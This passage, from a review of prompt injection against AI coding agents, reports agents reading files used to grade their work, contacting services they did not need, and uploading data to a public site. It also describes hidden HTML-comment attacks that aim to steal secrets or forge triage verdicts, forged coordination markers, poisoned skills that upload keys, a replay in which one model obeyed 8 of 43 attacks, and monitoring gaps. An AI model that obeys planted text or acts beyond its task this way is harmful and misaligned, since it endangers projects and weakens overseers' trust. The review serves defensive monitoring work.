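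Coordination is the largest group because several agents working on one repository need a way to avoid doing the same job twice. An issue thread suits this because every agent can read it, it outlasts any one session, and hidden notes do not clutter the page for people. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim to a job, waits eight seconds, and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest claim gets the job. Another project uses a hidden marker to send an issue to a particular Copilot agent.

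Coordination's two-thirds share of the findings partly reflects how many notes these agents write. Five projects produced 56% of the coordination findings. Of the 435 projects with any finding, 178 (41%) had coordination findings, only slightly more than had steering findings. But nearly half of the coordination markers were in comments, which the census sampled lightly, so the true number is probably much larger.

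The rate of coordination markers in new issues and pull requests rose from 1.9 per million in June to 10.1 in September, which accounts for most of the growth in hidden AI-directed text over those months. Attacks numbered 15, 5, 8 and 4 in the same four months, with no clear trend.

These markers are a security risk because they are plain text in a public thread. Anyone who can comment can type an identical one, and an agent that does not check the author may accept it as genuine. A forged approval would be more serious than a forged claim, which might only keep the project's agents away from an issue. The census found 47 markers, across 10 projects, that record an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check.

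Nobody has shown that such a forgery works. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the programs that read the markers check who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. If the programs don't check, a better model may not help, because in 533 of the 1,519 findings the marker is read by conventional software and an attacker would not have to fool a model.

This weakness has a simple fix, unlike prompt injection in general. GitHub records the author of each comment, so the software can ignore markers from outsiders. The researchers recommend granting permissions through a visible label or status that only maintainers can set.

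### Whom the attackers targeted

The paper lists all 43 attacks with their aims and targets, which allows a comparison of the two:

| Aim | Triage agent | CI agent | Review agent | Any agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Use the agent for a side job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 43 |

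A forged verdict might tell a triage agent to report that an issue has passed a check, so an agent meant to protect the project could let an attack through. The side jobs were mostly less serious. One account filed the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories, asking any agent that took the job to promote the account's projects first. Of the other 32 attacks, 24 addressed a project's own triage, CI or review agent.

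Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's workflow first. These nine were more carefully prepared than most of the malicious text Google found on the open web, which looked largely like experiments and pranks.

Some attackers may be researchers looking for bug bounties. Most did not use throwaway accounts. Among the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years. The targeted project can't easily tell whether an attacker wants a bounty or intends to steal, and the text is equally dangerous to its agent either way.

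The attacks also tend to stay online. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still there with their hidden text intact, and only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

The average of one in 3.3 million is misleading for a prominent project because attackers choose their targets. The census found four attacks in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, the last of them in item number 28,901. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so the rate there is about one attack per 7,200 items, more than 400 times the overall rate.

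### Replaying the attacks on five models

To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 to five models, each set up as the kind of agent the attack targeted. The models could call tools to run a command, read a file, add labels or post a comment. The researchers recorded these calls but did not carry them out. Each model responded once to each attack.

| Model | Carried out the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
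|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Luna carried out 19% of the attacks, seven fully and one in part. It followed four of the eight attacks that sought a forged verdict, four of the 19 that sought secrets, and none of the side jobs. Without the eleven nearly identical bait issues, its rate was 25%. Seven of its eight failures happened when it was working as a triage agent. This is a concern because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to pick a small, cheap model.

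The other four models resisted in different ways. Sonnet often completed the task and named the injection, so the maintainer could act on it. Opus returned no answer in about half the cases, which blocked the attack but left the issue unsorted. Terra usually did neither and ignored the hidden text without comment. Even if the attacks are treated as independent, zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

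None of the attacks succeeded once the researchers removed HTML comments. This was almost certain to happen, because every attack was in an HTML comment and the scoring did not count an action that the same model also took without the hidden text. The comparison shows that the hidden text caused Luna's eight failures, but not how well the filter would work against attackers who knew about it, since they could put their instructions in visible text.

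GitHub already uses this filter for Copilot cloud agent, so the agent does not receive text that users put in HTML comments. GitHub also withholds comments posted by users without write access, which works against visible attacks too. Removing every hidden HTML comment would break the coordination markers, so Nakibly and Babo suggest removing only those written by outsiders.

The replay is a rough guide to what would happen on GitHub. The test stopped after one response, so an agent that looked at a file first and attacked on its next step would have counted as safe. Simulated tools can also make attacks look more successful than they are. Of the 55 attack routes that failed in live tests by Isbarov and colleagues, one benchmark made 8 look successful. Luna's request to print a secret might not lead to a theft, because the real workflow may hold no secret or may block the command.

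*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found low success rates for injections that people had published on web pages. It covered 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised such pages. Success peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

### Rare attacks and high laboratory rates

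The laboratory rates for malicious rule files and error messages, some above 80%, may seem hard to reconcile with one attack in 3.3 million items. But they measure different things. Prevalence is how often an agent meets an attack, and a laboratory success rate is how often the attack works once the agent has met it. The expected number of successful attacks depends on both:

```
successes = items read x share containing an attack x success rate
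```

At GitHub's average rate, a triage agent that reads 10,000 items a year would encounter an attack about once in 330 years, so the success rate would hardly matter. At the rate for Gemini CLI's repository, it would encounter about 1.4 attacks a year. At Luna's 19% success rate, one of those would succeed roughly every four years, and at 84%, more than one would succeed every year. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts because they assume that attacks keep coming at the same rate and that every successful attack does harm.

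The attacks and the agents also differ. Researchers design laboratory attacks to succeed, often through a channel the agent trusts, such as a rule file. They usually turn off approval prompts, and many of the models they tested are now old. The attacks in the census came from people of widely varying skill, and the replay used current models. So the 19% is not a correction to the laboratory rates or evidence that agents have become safer.

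Attacks planted in READMEs can succeed often in tests, but they were rare in the census. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports a test in which agents followed planted instructions up to 85% of the time. The census found attacks in four of two million READMEs. Those four contained two distinct attacks, each with a copy in a renamed repository.

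*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI and judged 496 of them, or 3.7%, exploitable. The census found only 24 attacks on projects' own agents, so attackers seem not to have targeted most of these workflows. That could change quickly, since posting an issue is free. Even a low rate of attacks can be serious, because one successful attack can spread, as happened through a stolen publishing token in the Cline compromise.

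### What the census could not count

The census's largest omission is probably attacks written in visible text. Khan's test attack was in an issue title that anyone could read, so the census would not have counted it. The README test used instructions that looked like normal setup steps. All 15 people who reviewed samples of those files missed the instructions, so an attacker may have little need to hide them.

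The census also covers only public text in a few places, leaving out private repositories, source code, commit messages and rule files. It doesn't include what a tool or service sends to an agent during a run, so it would miss the malicious error messages in *CARI* and the fake Sentry reports. The absence of attacks in comments is weak evidence that they are rare there, because the archive held so few comments. The figure of one in 3.3 million is therefore a lower limit for the text the researchers studied, and it doesn't measure attacks through other channels.

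Nakibly and Babo found no attacks in the READMEs of 250,000 new repositories and concluded that attackers do not operate in less visible projects. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. At the rate they found among popular projects, four in two million, 250,000 READMEs would contain an average of 0.5 attacks, so finding none would be the most likely result even if new repositories were just as dangerous.

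Their comparison with the open web has a similar weakness. They put the rate of hidden AI-directed text at 16 per million items on GitHub and about 13 per million pages on the web. But the web figure includes injections that Khodayari and colleagues found through other search services, outside the 1.2 billion addresses in the denominator. Without those, which are about a fifth of the total, the web's rate is about 10 per million. That study also searched for phrases, a method that worked badly on GitHub, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

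## What security monitoring sees when an agent is misled

A census of public text can show how often people plant attacks, but a company has to search its own records to find out whether one of its agents followed such an attack. Gumbley and Ryan doubted that traditional monitoring tools would detect this. Recent tests largely support them and show that detection is difficult because the text that misleads an agent and the damage that follows usually end up in separate records, with nothing to connect them.

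### One installation in four records

Suppose the bug report in the date-parsing example contains a stranger's advice to install a helper package, and the agent installs it. The package's installation script reads the developer's SSH key and sends it to an outside server. The agent then fixes the function, and the tests pass.

An investigator might have four kinds of records. A repository scan checks the project's files and dependencies. Endpoint telemetry logs the programs, files and connections on the developer's machine, and network logs cover the traffic that leaves it. The transcript, logged by the harness, contains the model's messages, its tool calls and their results during the run.

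| Record | What it would contain | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Repository scan | The new dependency, if the agent added it to the project's list | The bug report, and anything the script did on the machine |
| Endpoint telemetry | The install command, the user account, the program that started it, and perhaps the script's access to the key | The bug report, and the model's reason for the command |
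| Network logs | Connections to the package registry and the outside server | The encrypted contents, and often the program responsible |
| Transcript | The bug report, the install command and whatever the command printed | The files and servers the script used |

The endpoint log entry for the install command shows the developer's account, because the agent runs under it. The entry may also show that the harness started the command, so an analyst can tell that the agent ran it. But the agent might install a dozen packages that week for good reasons, and those entries would look much the same. The operating system never receives the model's context, so its log can't show whether the developer asked for the package, the model chose it, or a stranger suggested it.

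The transcript, by contrast, may not show what a script does when it runs. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a poisoned skill that tells an agent to run a script before reporting its results. The script uploads the user's private login keys and then performs the check the task called for. The transcript shows only one tool call that finished successfully. A log of system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, shows an upload program opening a private key and then contacting an outside server.

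A transcript on the developer's machine is also open to tampering. In the *CARI* tests, neither Codex nor Claude Code stopped any attempt to make the agent delete its history. The harness can reduce this risk by immediately copying each new entry to another machine. The agent's summary of its work is even weaker evidence, as NVIDIA's altered pull request showed.

### Malware that used the victims' AI tools

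In the Nx compromise of August 2025, malware used AI tools on developers' machines. Nx is a popular program for building large software projects. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the maintainers' account, describes how attackers exploited an injection flaw in the project's GitHub Actions to steal its npm publishing token. For four hours on 26 August, they published malicious versions of several packages, which searched users' machines for sensitive data and uploaded it to public GitHub repositories.

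*The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a post on a personal blog, adds that the malware used AI command-line tools to search for data, and calls this the first documented case of its kind. It counts 2,180 compromised GitHub accounts and 2,349 stolen credentials. Its subtitle says these developers "Got Hacked By Their Own AI Assistants", which overstates the AI tools' role. According to the maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the malicious packages themselves contained code to scan the file system and collect credentials. The number of compromised accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many thefts needed an AI tool.

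In the Nx case, the malware was already running under the developer's account and could give an AI tool instructions as if it were the user, so this was not indirect prompt injection. An installation started the agent, the reverse of the order in the date-parsing example.

That reversal might help defenders. Developers' agents routinely install packages, but few legitimate packages have a reason to start an AI assistant during installation. Defenders could write a narrow rule to detect this, using endpoint telemetry that records which program started which. A legitimate package that sets up an AI tool would also trigger the rule.

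Network logs would have been less useful, because many developers connect to GitHub and AI providers every day. The evidence easiest for victims to check was on GitHub. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces the maintainers' advice to look in the account's audit log for a new repository with a distinctive name. A company that collected only endpoint and network records would not have had that log.

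The maintainers have since adopted trusted publishing and a manual approval step for releases. These changes protect future releases, but security teams still have to use monitoring to find the machines that ran the compromised release.

### Agents and their behavioural twins

A company has to know that an agent exists before it can collect the agent's transcript. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether software can find agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. Like many ordinary developer tools, agents keep a connection open to a remote service and run commands between messages, so this pattern alone doesn't identify them.

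Canale and Soulis describe each running program p by two sets of features:

```
x(p) = (behaviour(p), identity(p))
```

A program's behaviour covers the other programs it starts and the number, timing and size of its connections. Its identity covers names, such as the publisher of the software or the address of the remote service. Two programs are behavioural twins if they behave identically but have different identities. For example, one might send requests to a language model and the other to a package index. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so if only one is an agent, the detector misclassifies one of them.

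This is true by definition, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, so it is more useful to ask how closely real developer tools resemble agents. They built 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, including three exact twins and five ordinary developer tasks, and ran each one five times on one workstation. The first of their two behavioural rules flagged any interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell. The second applied the same test to any program. Their own tool, Agent Detector, also checks whether the remote service is a known provider of language models.

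| Detector | Agents flagged | Harmless workloads flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | No flags |
| Interpreter rule | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 69% |
| Any-program rule | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 71% |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 100% |

These counts use the majority result of the five runs. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins. The fourth false alarm was an ordinary npm installation that ran a script, the kind of event an investigator would want to examine in the date-parsing example. Outside the test set, the any-program rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer.

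The 69% and 71% would not hold on a company's computers, because more than half of the programs in the test were agents. If only one program in 100 were an agent and the interpreter rule had the same error rates, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The real figure might be higher, since the researchers chose harmless programs that were hard to distinguish from agents.

Agent Detector's perfect score also overstates how well it works. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and the researchers had corrected the tool after seeing earlier results on the same tests. They also scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. Agent Detector recognises some model services from recent network lookups, which Windows keeps for only a few minutes, so its hourly scan could miss an agent that was still running. In a separate test, 15 of 40 scans found an agent that connected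 intermittently. Recording lookups continuously would help, but the sensor would have to run all the time.

The study doesn't rule out using behaviour to tell agents from ordinary tools. Real agents may have a distinctive timing pattern, such as a command that regularly follows the end of a model's response. Canale and Soulis tested only two simple rules and left richer ones to future work. Their synthetic agents also did no real tasks, so nobody yet knows how well either approach works across a company.

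Even a detector that identified agents perfectly would not detect attacks. In the date-parsing example, it would report the same agent and the same model provider whether the developer or a stranger had suggested the package. The two installations could also behave identically until the script opened the key. A security team can use Agent Detector to find which machines need better records.

### Eighteen attacks and fourteen alerts

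AgentSpy looks for harmful actions instead of agents. It runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls of the agent and every program it starts. Fixed rules then raise an alert for any of four kinds of action:

- reading passwords or private keys
- changing or deleting files outside the project's workspace
- running programs from untrusted locations or gaining extra privileges
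- contacting a server that is not on the task's list.

Bühler and colleagues tested these rules on five attacks from a public benchmark, each using a skill with a malicious script. The attacks stole data, destroyed data, disrupted the machine, installed malware or planted a backdoor. Codex, running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, performed each task five times with an instruction to use the script and five times without that instruction. The script stayed in the folder in both conditions, so the experiment also tested whether its presence alone would raise an alert.

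| Condition | Runs | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction present, and the injected behaviour occurred | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Instruction present, but the behaviour did not occur | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Instruction removed | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The rules caught 78% of the attacks that took place and raised no false alarms. The four attacks they missed were all backdoor attacks, in which a script added an attacker's address to the project's list of Git remotes, the places Git can send code to. The list is a file inside the workspace, where AgentSpy allows changes, and adding an address to it makes no network connection. The rules would have raised an alert only if the agent had later sent code to that address, which it never did.

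A rule against new remotes would catch the change earlier, but it would also flag developers who add one for a good reason. Bühler and colleagues suggest such a rule only for tasks that should not need a new remote. Preventing the change may be simpler. Codex's default local sandbox should block it by making the `.git` folder read-only.

The backdoor points to a wider gap in rules like these, which have to let an agent change files in the workspace because that is its job. In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents wrote malicious code into the project, and AgentSpy's general rules would probably not trigger until somebody ran it. A scan or review of the changed code could catch it sooner. Rules that check one system call at a time may also miss a harmful sequence of permitted tool calls.

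The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the 32 runs without injected behaviour covered only five tasks. Even if those runs are treated as independent, zero false alarms is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. The list of permitted servers also has to suit each task. A developer's agent normally needs package registries and documentation sites, and each server added to the list is another destination an attack can use without raising an alert.

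Agents also behave strangely when no attacker is involved. In another part of the study, Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test three times. In 16 of them (18%), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. The agent contacted services it didn't need in eight cases and read the files used to grade its work in six. The paper also describes an incident disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent uploaded data to a public site to get a web address it could cite. Someone reading a network log could easily mistake that upload for data theft.

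Monitoring at this level may not slow agents down much. Across 12 comparisons of ten runs with monitoring and ten without, there was no significant difference in running time. But times varied so much that only a large slowdown would have been detectable. In one comparison, the median run took 32% longer with monitoring, but that difference could have been due to chance.

AgentSpy is better suited to checking a skill before anyone uses it than to protecting a developer's machine. It lets an attack finish inside a disposable environment so that each step can raise an alert. On a developer's laptop, the alert might arrive after the attacker has already stolen a key.

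### Gaps that existed before agents

Conventional monitoring already had trouble reconstructing attacks on software packages. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) re-enacted seven such attacks on Windows and Linux machines and in containers. The attacks, which did not depend on AI agents, included malicious packages on npm and PyPI, a stolen build credential and a tampered machine-learning model. The researchers knew every step, so they could measure how much of each attack a defender could recover from the logs.

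The study looked for up to five steps in each attack: installation, use of a credential, download of more code, an outbound connection and data theft. On average, a single type of log revealed 26% of the expected steps. The best single type for each attack revealed 39%, and all the available logs together revealed 48%.

According to the study's abstract, combining two sources improved reconstruction by about 1.6 times. That figure compares the 64% of steps recovered by the best pairs, which the researchers could test in only three of the seven attacks, with the 39% recovered by single sources in six. The increase from 39% to 48% is a better guide to what more logging might achieve, although it also compares slightly different sets of attacks.

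Tan and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. In the first, no log contains usable evidence of a step. In the second, the evidence exists but lacks a shared identifier, such as a process number, to connect it to the next step. In the third, the evidence is ambiguous because a malicious installation looks like a legitimate one. Even with all the logs, they could not trace a continuous path between any two successive steps. They classed four connections as plausible based on their timing and four as gaps.

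The low percentages partly reflect the cautious rules the researchers used to recognise each step. When they checked the raw logs for 14 missing steps, they attributed ten of the misses to the rules and four to ambiguous evidence. By a looser standard, 37 of 47 attack actions (79%) left some trace. These included all 31 actions in stages such as initial access, persistence and data theft, but only six of the 16 (38%) in which the attacker explored the machine or gathered data and credentials, mostly because that activity took place in memory. A skilled investigator with enough time and some idea of where to look could therefore find more than 48% of the steps.

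Traces of an attack can be very sparse. In one npm attack, 51 of 188,270 log records (0.03%) contained known signs of the attack. A company that keeps only a sample of its logs to save money could easily discard a vital record. Combining several sources made the results less sensitive to sampling.

Signs of installation or download matched 74 periods of harmless activity as well as the seven attacks. Adding context, by also requiring signs of later steps, cut the harmless matches to 21 and still caught all seven attacks. That reduction is useful, but it leaves three false alarms for every attack, on a test system where attacks were far more common than in ordinary work.

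The record of an attack through an agent can have all of these gaps, plus one at the beginning. Even a perfect reconstruction would start with the install command and leave out the bug report that led to it.

### 3,300 false alarms for one attack

Suppose a company scans GitHub text before its agents read it, and the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. That sounds like a good scanner. At the census's average of one hidden attack in 3.3 million items, however,

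```
false alarms per attack = 0.001 x 3,300,000 = 3,300
```

If an analyst spent five minutes on each alarm, finding one attack would take 275 hours, or about seven working weeks, assuming the scanner catches every attack. If it caught half, there would be 6,600 false alarms for each attack it found. For one false alarm per attack, the scanner could wrongly flag only one harmless item in 3.3 million, and the models in the census were far less accurate than that.

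The burden of false alarms depends heavily on who uses the scanner. In the repository for Google's Gemini CLI, about one item in 7,200 was an attack. At that rate, the same scanner would produce seven false alarms per attack, which a maintainer of a prominent project might accept. For an obscure project, automatically removing outsiders' hidden comments would make more sense because it doesn't take an analyst's time.

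The census rate applies to hidden text on GitHub, and nobody has a comparable rate for commands on developers' machines. False alarms are still easy to estimate. If a company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, analysts will get 50 false alarms a day even if nobody attacks.

Showing that a monitor is accurate enough also takes a lot of testing. To be reasonably confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,700 independent harmless runs without any alarms, whereas AgentSpy's test had 32 harmless runs.

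Ranking alerts by severity can help analysts work through the backlog. A program that opens a private key and then contacts an unfamiliar server deserves attention first, whatever text the agent had read. Text that sounds like an instruction is a weak signal, because legitimate documentation and error messages often contain instructions.

### Linking the text to its effect

A monitoring system could connect the records when it creates them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should expect some attacks to succeed and should keep logs at every stage of an application's work. These logs would include the text an application retrieves and its source, the arguments of tool calls, and the tools' output. The paper is a position paper with no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how many attacks this logging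 would catch.

For the misled installation, a linked record would need three parts:

| Part | What to save | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | A copy of the bug report, its address, its author and the time the agent read it | Who wrote the advice, and which other agents read it? |
| Tool call | The install command and any approval | Did a person agree to it? |
| System effect | The programs, files and connections that followed | Did the script take the key? |

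The harness could give each tool call a number and record which process it started. Endpoint software could then attach that number to every later process in the same chain. This would repair one of the broken connections that Tan and colleagues found, at least for commands that an agent starts. The research system AgentSight already does part of this by matching an agent's actions to the model messages that led to them.

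Linked records would help most after an alert. An investigator who saw that a key had left the machine could trace the leak back to the bug report, get the report removed and check every other agent that had read it. With endpoint telemetry alone, the team might remove the package but leave the bug report online, where other agents could read it. Linked records could also help rank alerts, since an unfamiliar package is more worrying if its name first appeared in a stranger's comment than if the developer typed it.

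An investigator would still not know for certain which text led to the command. The record can show that the bug report was in the context when the model requested the installation, but 40 other pieces of text may have been there too. The investigator could replay the run in isolation with and without the bug report. Because models vary from run to run, this would take several replays and would identify only a likely cause. If another agent had restated the advice first, as Seer did in Tenet's test, the record would also have to cover that agent's work.

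The storage a log needs depends on its design. Suppose a run has 200 tool calls, and each adds 2,000 tokens to the context. A log that stores each new piece of text once and refers back to it would hold 400,000 tokens of text, or about 1.6 megabytes at four bytes per token. Saving the full context at every step would take about 40 million tokens, or 160 megabytes, because each copy repeats almost everything before it. System-call logs take additional space, which AgentSpy limits by leaving out frequent calls that don't identify a file, program or server.

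Random sampling would undo much of the benefit of linking records. If a company independently sampled a quarter of its source texts, a quarter of its tool calls and a quarter of its system records, it would have all three for only 1.6% of events. Keeping complete records for a quarter of the runs would be better, but an attack in any other run would leave no linked record.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. An agent's transcript can include source code, customer data, passwords the agent has read and a developer's private questions. Copying it all to a central log creates a new target for thieves. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn about this risk, citing a travel agent whose log stores a customer's full card details. They recommend measuring how much sensitive data a system removes before it writes the log, and recording who reads the log.

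Canale and Soulis never read prompts, conversations or file contents, but they point out that even hourly reports can build up into a timeline of when a particular person works with an agent. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council. Canale and Soulis's approach is sensible for finding agents, but it leaves out the text an investigator needs to explain an attack.

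One compromise is to store a digital fingerprint of each text instead of the text itself. A fingerprint can prove that a web page has changed, but it can't restore the version the agent read, which an attacker may have since edited or deleted. Another option is to keep an encrypted copy for a few weeks and let staff open it only for an investigation. This would preserve the evidence with less intrusion, but the team would have to find the attack before the copy expired.

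Some companies can't create these records on their own. If an agent runs in a provider's cloud, the customer's endpoint software can't observe it, and the provider decides which logs to share. Zhang and colleagues want providers to give outsiders limited access to the necessary records. Records kept on a CI machine may also be lost if the machine is deleted when the job ends. Linked records stored outside the triage agent's disposable machines might have shown whether the theft of Cline's publishing token began with an issue title.
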